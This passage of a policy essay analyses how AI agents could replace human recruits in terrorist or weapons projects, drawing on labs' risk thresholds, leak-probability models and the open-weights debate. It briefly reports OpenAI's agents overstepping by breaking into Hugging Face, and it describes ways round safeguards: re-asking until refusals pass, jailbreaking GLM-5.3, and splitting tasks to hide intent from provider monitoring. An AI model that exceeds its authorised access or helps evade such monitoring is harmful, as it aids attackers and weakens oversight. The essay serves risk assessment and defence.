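| OpenAI High, hacking | attackers operate on a larger scale | more attacks |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | people with basic technical training create and use them | new attackers |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | a well-funded team manages without a world-leading specialist | one scarce job |
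| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | actors with low to medium resources cause additional severe harm | new attackers or more attacks |
| Google, hacking | attackers cause additional severe harm through high-impact attacks | more or worse attacks |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which is close to OpenAI's High threshold, concerns individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. A model that only saved money for a state's existing weapons program would not meet Anthropic's threshold.

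To meet Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, a model must be able to replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars whose members have recent doctorates from top universities. Without AI, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model that meets the threshold could let the team complete the whole project and produce a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

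This is the multiplied-steps model with one job unfilled. The specialist's salary might be a tiny part of the budget, so using an AI agent instead would hardly change the cost, but it could raise the chance of success from almost zero. A measure based only on money would not capture this danger. Anthropic's threshold makes sense for a group like Aum. The company revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the danger more closely, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

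Google DeepMind relies on expected harm, which combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it considers the help a model gives to actors with low to medium resources, while its hacking threshold applies to any attacker. Cheaper attacks can increase expected harm by happening more often, so a model that lowers their cost can meet the hacking threshold if the additional harm is severe. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* states that the company assesses how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

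In April 2026 Google added a lower level, for models that could help cause significant but not severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Such levels are meant to help the company spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), an announcement that Google updated that month. A crude attack on the scale of Aum's might fall within this lower level.

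### Thresholds that mention a price

Anthropic and Google set a cost limit for agents only in their thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google's is met if a model can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Both thresholds set *s* at 1 in the formula, but Google's requires an *r* of about 1, while Anthropic's allows an *r* of up to 5. A model can therefore meet Anthropic's threshold even if it raises the cost of $9 million of staff work to $45 million. Such a model could still be valuable because a company can run more copies of it than there are researchers it could hire. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who has money but can't recruit. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where this kind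 of automation could threaten international security, although for now it tests only for the automation of AI research.

### Which attacker to compare with

How large a saving looks also depends on what the attacker could have used instead. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with having no generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic assumes the attacker could use the best AI models of 2023, which makes its comparison a little stricter than the other two.

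All three use a fixed starting point, which prevents a series of small changes from going unnoticed. If each of five successive models cuts the cost of an attack by 30 percent, none may seem alarming compared with the one before, but together they cut the cost from $10 million to $1.68 million.

However, Google DeepMind also considers what other companies' public models can do when it decides whether to release its own. If a similar model is already available with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may judge that its release adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker will use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one determines how easy an attack is. Anthropic cites a similar problem as its reason for separating the safeguards it plans to adopt alone from those it thinks the whole industry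 needs.

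## Staff as a source of leaks, refusals and detection

Hiring staff exposes an attacker to security risks as well as wage bills. Anyone a group approaches may refuse and remember the offer, and anyone who joins may inform the police, defect or attract attention. The need for people could therefore hold back even a group that has money and can find skilled recruits. Replacing recruits with AI agents would weaken this obstacle and save money.

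### Control against secrecy

Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton University, argues in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008) that terrorist leaders face a trade-off between control and secrecy. Leaders have to delegate attacks, fundraising and recruitment to people who often disagree with them. Recruits who are good at violence tend to want more of it than the leaders think useful. Members in hiding also know less about the political situation, and isolation can lead them to value action for its own sake.

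Leaders can respond with instructions, reports and punishment, but all of these carry risks. In Shapiro's mathematical model, the leader knows the best target and the operative does not. A message improves the operative's choice but gives the government a chance to identify them. Suppose an attack without a message succeeds 60 percent of the time and is aimed at the right target 50 percent of the time, so the leader gets the desired result 30 percent of the time. If a message raises the chance of the right target to 90 percent but cuts the chance of success to 45 percent, the leader gets that result 41 percent of the time. If the police are more watchful and the message cuts the chance of success to 30 percent, the leader gets it only 27 percent of the time and does better to stay silent.

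Many groups keep records despite the danger. Shapiro found organization charts, expense reports and similar paperwork in groups as different as Italy's Red Brigades, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo. Some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Southeast Asia, made members report their travel expenses to detect corruption. Such records also help governments. A US Defense Department database holds more than a million documents collected during American operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere.

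Refusals also endanger a group, because people who refuse can reveal what they were told. In early 2004 Noordin Mohammad Top, who led a breakaway faction of Jemaah Islamiyah, asked one of its mid-level commanders for operatives, money and explosives. The commander refused because he understood jihad differently, but he now knew of the plan. If one person in five agrees to join, a group that needs ten recruits must approach 50 people, and 40 of them will know something about the plan but have no commitment to the group.

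Shapiro's book *The terrorist's dilemma* extends this argument with historical cases. According to a 2015 review in Social Science Space, the book concludes that the need for secrecy usually keeps terrorists from operating effectively. Shapiro regards al-Qaeda at the time of the September 11 attacks as an exception, because it had a degree of security in Afghanistan that he thinks terrorist groups can no longer have.

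### The chance that somebody talks

If each of a group's *n* members has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that they all keep the secret that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one exposes the group is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent, a group of five has about a 5 percent chance of exposure in a year, while a group of 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed.

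The 1 percent is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders revealed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. The estimates range from about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year.

| People who know | *p* = 1% | Grimes's highest estimate | Grimes's lowest estimate |
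|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 65,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 23% |

Grimes wanted to show that huge scientific hoaxes would soon come out, so he chose assumptions that favored the conspirators. The PRISM estimate, for example, counts all 30,000 NSA employees, although far fewer probably knew about the program, which makes each person look more discreet than they were. Using only secrets that came out makes people look less discreet. The estimates are also based on government employees. Someone asked by an acquaintance to help with mass murder has a much stronger reason to go to the police, so for a terrorist group even 1 percent could be too low.

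### The Soviet program and its defectors

A 1 percent chance per person of leaking each year is too high to fit the Soviet biological weapons program. If 1,000 people had known about it, that rate would have given it a one in 23,000 chance of staying secret for even one year. Biopreparat operated for 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist, defected to Britain in 1989. He described a program ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected, and Alibek confirmed this after defecting in 1992.

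A much lower value of *p* fits this history better. Suppose the program had an even chance of staying secret for 16 years. If all 65,000 employees could have exposed it, each had a yearly chance of doing so of about one in 1.5 million. If only 5,000 knew enough, the chance was about one in 115,000, which is within Grimes's range. Both figures assume a constant staff, but the actual staff grew. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accounts for a changing number of people by adding up the risk over time.

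The Soviet program was never completely secret. After the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet authorities had to explain the deaths, which they blamed on tainted meat. The formula covers leaks by insiders but not accidents that outsiders notice. Exposure also did less damage to the Soviet Union than it would do to a small group. The program continued for about three years after Pasechnik's defection, whereas police who learn of a terrorist cell can arrest all of its members.

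### Compartments and punishment

The formula multiplies the individual chances together, which is correct only if each person's silence is independent of everyone else's. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) makes the same assumption. The assumption was false in the Soviet program. Laboratories kept their work secret from one another, so most employees could have revealed only a fragment of the program, and far fewer than 65,000 could have exposed all of it.

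KGB surveillance and the fear of punishment also lowered everyone's *p*. This pressure weakened for everyone at once when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Alibek and another weapons scientist, Sergei Popov, defected the following year.

Suppose that nobody talks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth discipline breaks down and each person has a 10 percent chance of talking. The average is still 1 percent per person per year. But for 1,000 people the yearly chance of exposure is now about 10 percent instead of nearly 100, because it depends almost entirely on whether discipline breaks down. For five people it is 4 percent, hardly different from before. If a state can watch and punish its employees, a large staff therefore adds much less to the risk of exposure than the simple formula implies.

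Terrorist leaders can also divide up knowledge and punish members, but they have no border guards or secret police, and Shapiro notes that operatives can threaten their leaders in return. The simple formula therefore probably fits a terrorist group better than it fits the Soviet Union, so AI agents would improve secrecy most for groups without a state.

### Agents in place of recruits

A three-year project might need either 100 people or five people with agents. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it each year, the group of 100 has a 5 percent chance of keeping the secret to the end, while the group of five has an 86 percent chance. The smaller group is 17 times as likely to avoid exposure, even if its agents are no better or cheaper than the recruits they replace. The gain is much smaller for a team of ten, since cutting it to two raises the chance from 74 to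 94 percent.

Kempkey and colleagues make a similar point about planning an attack. A lone attacker used to have to choose between a manual, which cannot adapt to problems, and a human adviser, who might reveal the plot. An AI can adapt without adding another person who knows about it. But somebody may still notice the physical work, as the residents of Kameido noticed the smell from Aum's building.

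Agents also remove some of the disagreements that Shapiro describes, since they do not join for excitement or steal the group's money. But they can misjudge what their users want, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A criminal group whose agents made a similar mistake would risk discovery without gaining anything.

### Providers compared with informers

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can train it to refuse dangerous requests, keep records of its use and close accounts. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts, but some of the group's intrusions had already succeeded.

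| | Human recruit | Hosted agent | Downloaded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | may refuse and tell others | may refuse, but the user can rephrase or try another model | the user can often remove refusals |
| Knowledge of the project | often one part | whatever the user sends, which the provider can also read | whatever the user sends |
| Knowledge of the attackers | names, faces and places | account and payment details, which may be false | none that leaves the computer |
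| Who can report it | the recruit | the provider | nobody, unless someone searches the computer |

Shapiro's trade-off applies to hosted agents in a new form. The more a group tells an agent about its aims, the better the agent can work and the more the provider can see. A group can hide its purpose by giving each copy of the agent a small task, as GTG-1002's software did, but then the group's members must combine the results themselves.

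A provider can search millions of conversations for suspicious activity, which no police force could do with informers. But it can misread what it finds, as OpenAI's staff did when they dismissed an alert about their own agents. Losing an account is also much less serious for an attacker than being arrested, because the attacker can open another account.

Whether hosted agents are safer for an attacker than recruits depends on how many recruits they replace. Suppose each recruit has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing the group. A group that replaces 95 of its 100 people then reduces its risk if the provider's yearly chance of exposing it is below about 62 percent. For a group that replaces eight of its ten people, the threshold is about 8 percent. Even mediocre monitoring by the provider could therefore make up for the informers lost from a small plot, but a large plot would require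 very good monitoring.

### Models that anyone can download

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, bans and withdrawal all depend on controlling access, so a developer who releases the weights permanently loses all three. Training a model to refuse still has some effect, but users can often undo it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

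GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is the most capable open model for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to the model, but the company has since released the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

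Using a downloaded model does not hide a group from every outsider. AISI estimates that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but these are prices for using the developers' own services. A group that wants to avoid model providers must buy or rent powerful computers. Renting leaves payment records, though a company that rents out computers usually knows much less about what its customers are doing than a model provider does.

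### The dispute over open models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that this led dozens of technology companies to sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. In the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. They also argue that closed models can fail or be breached too, and that relying on a few of them is dangerous.

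Amodei did not sign. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he opposes banning open-weights models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he warns that capable open models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

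In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). If he is right and open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, as AISI found for hacking, such a model could become available for anyone to download between July 2027 and April 2028.

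Forlini cites Hugging Face's use of an open model against the July breach as evidence for the view that open models help defenders more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

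GLM-5.3 is an early test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits the argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been an open model in April, since little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it after a wave of serious software flaws in October. Harm has been limited partly because an exploit is only one step of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it. A month or two is also too short to rule out harm from attackers who are still preparing.

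Defenders can sometimes benefit from a capable model without open weights. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. But early access helps only the defenders a company chooses, and Hugging Face needed help immediately. The case for open models is therefore strongest in hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and write the fix.

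It is much weaker in biology. Amodei points out that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The companies' letter discusses attackers only in cybersecurity. Early warning from an informer or a provider would be especially valuable against a biological attack, but neither has a chance to warn anyone when a group works alone with a downloaded model.
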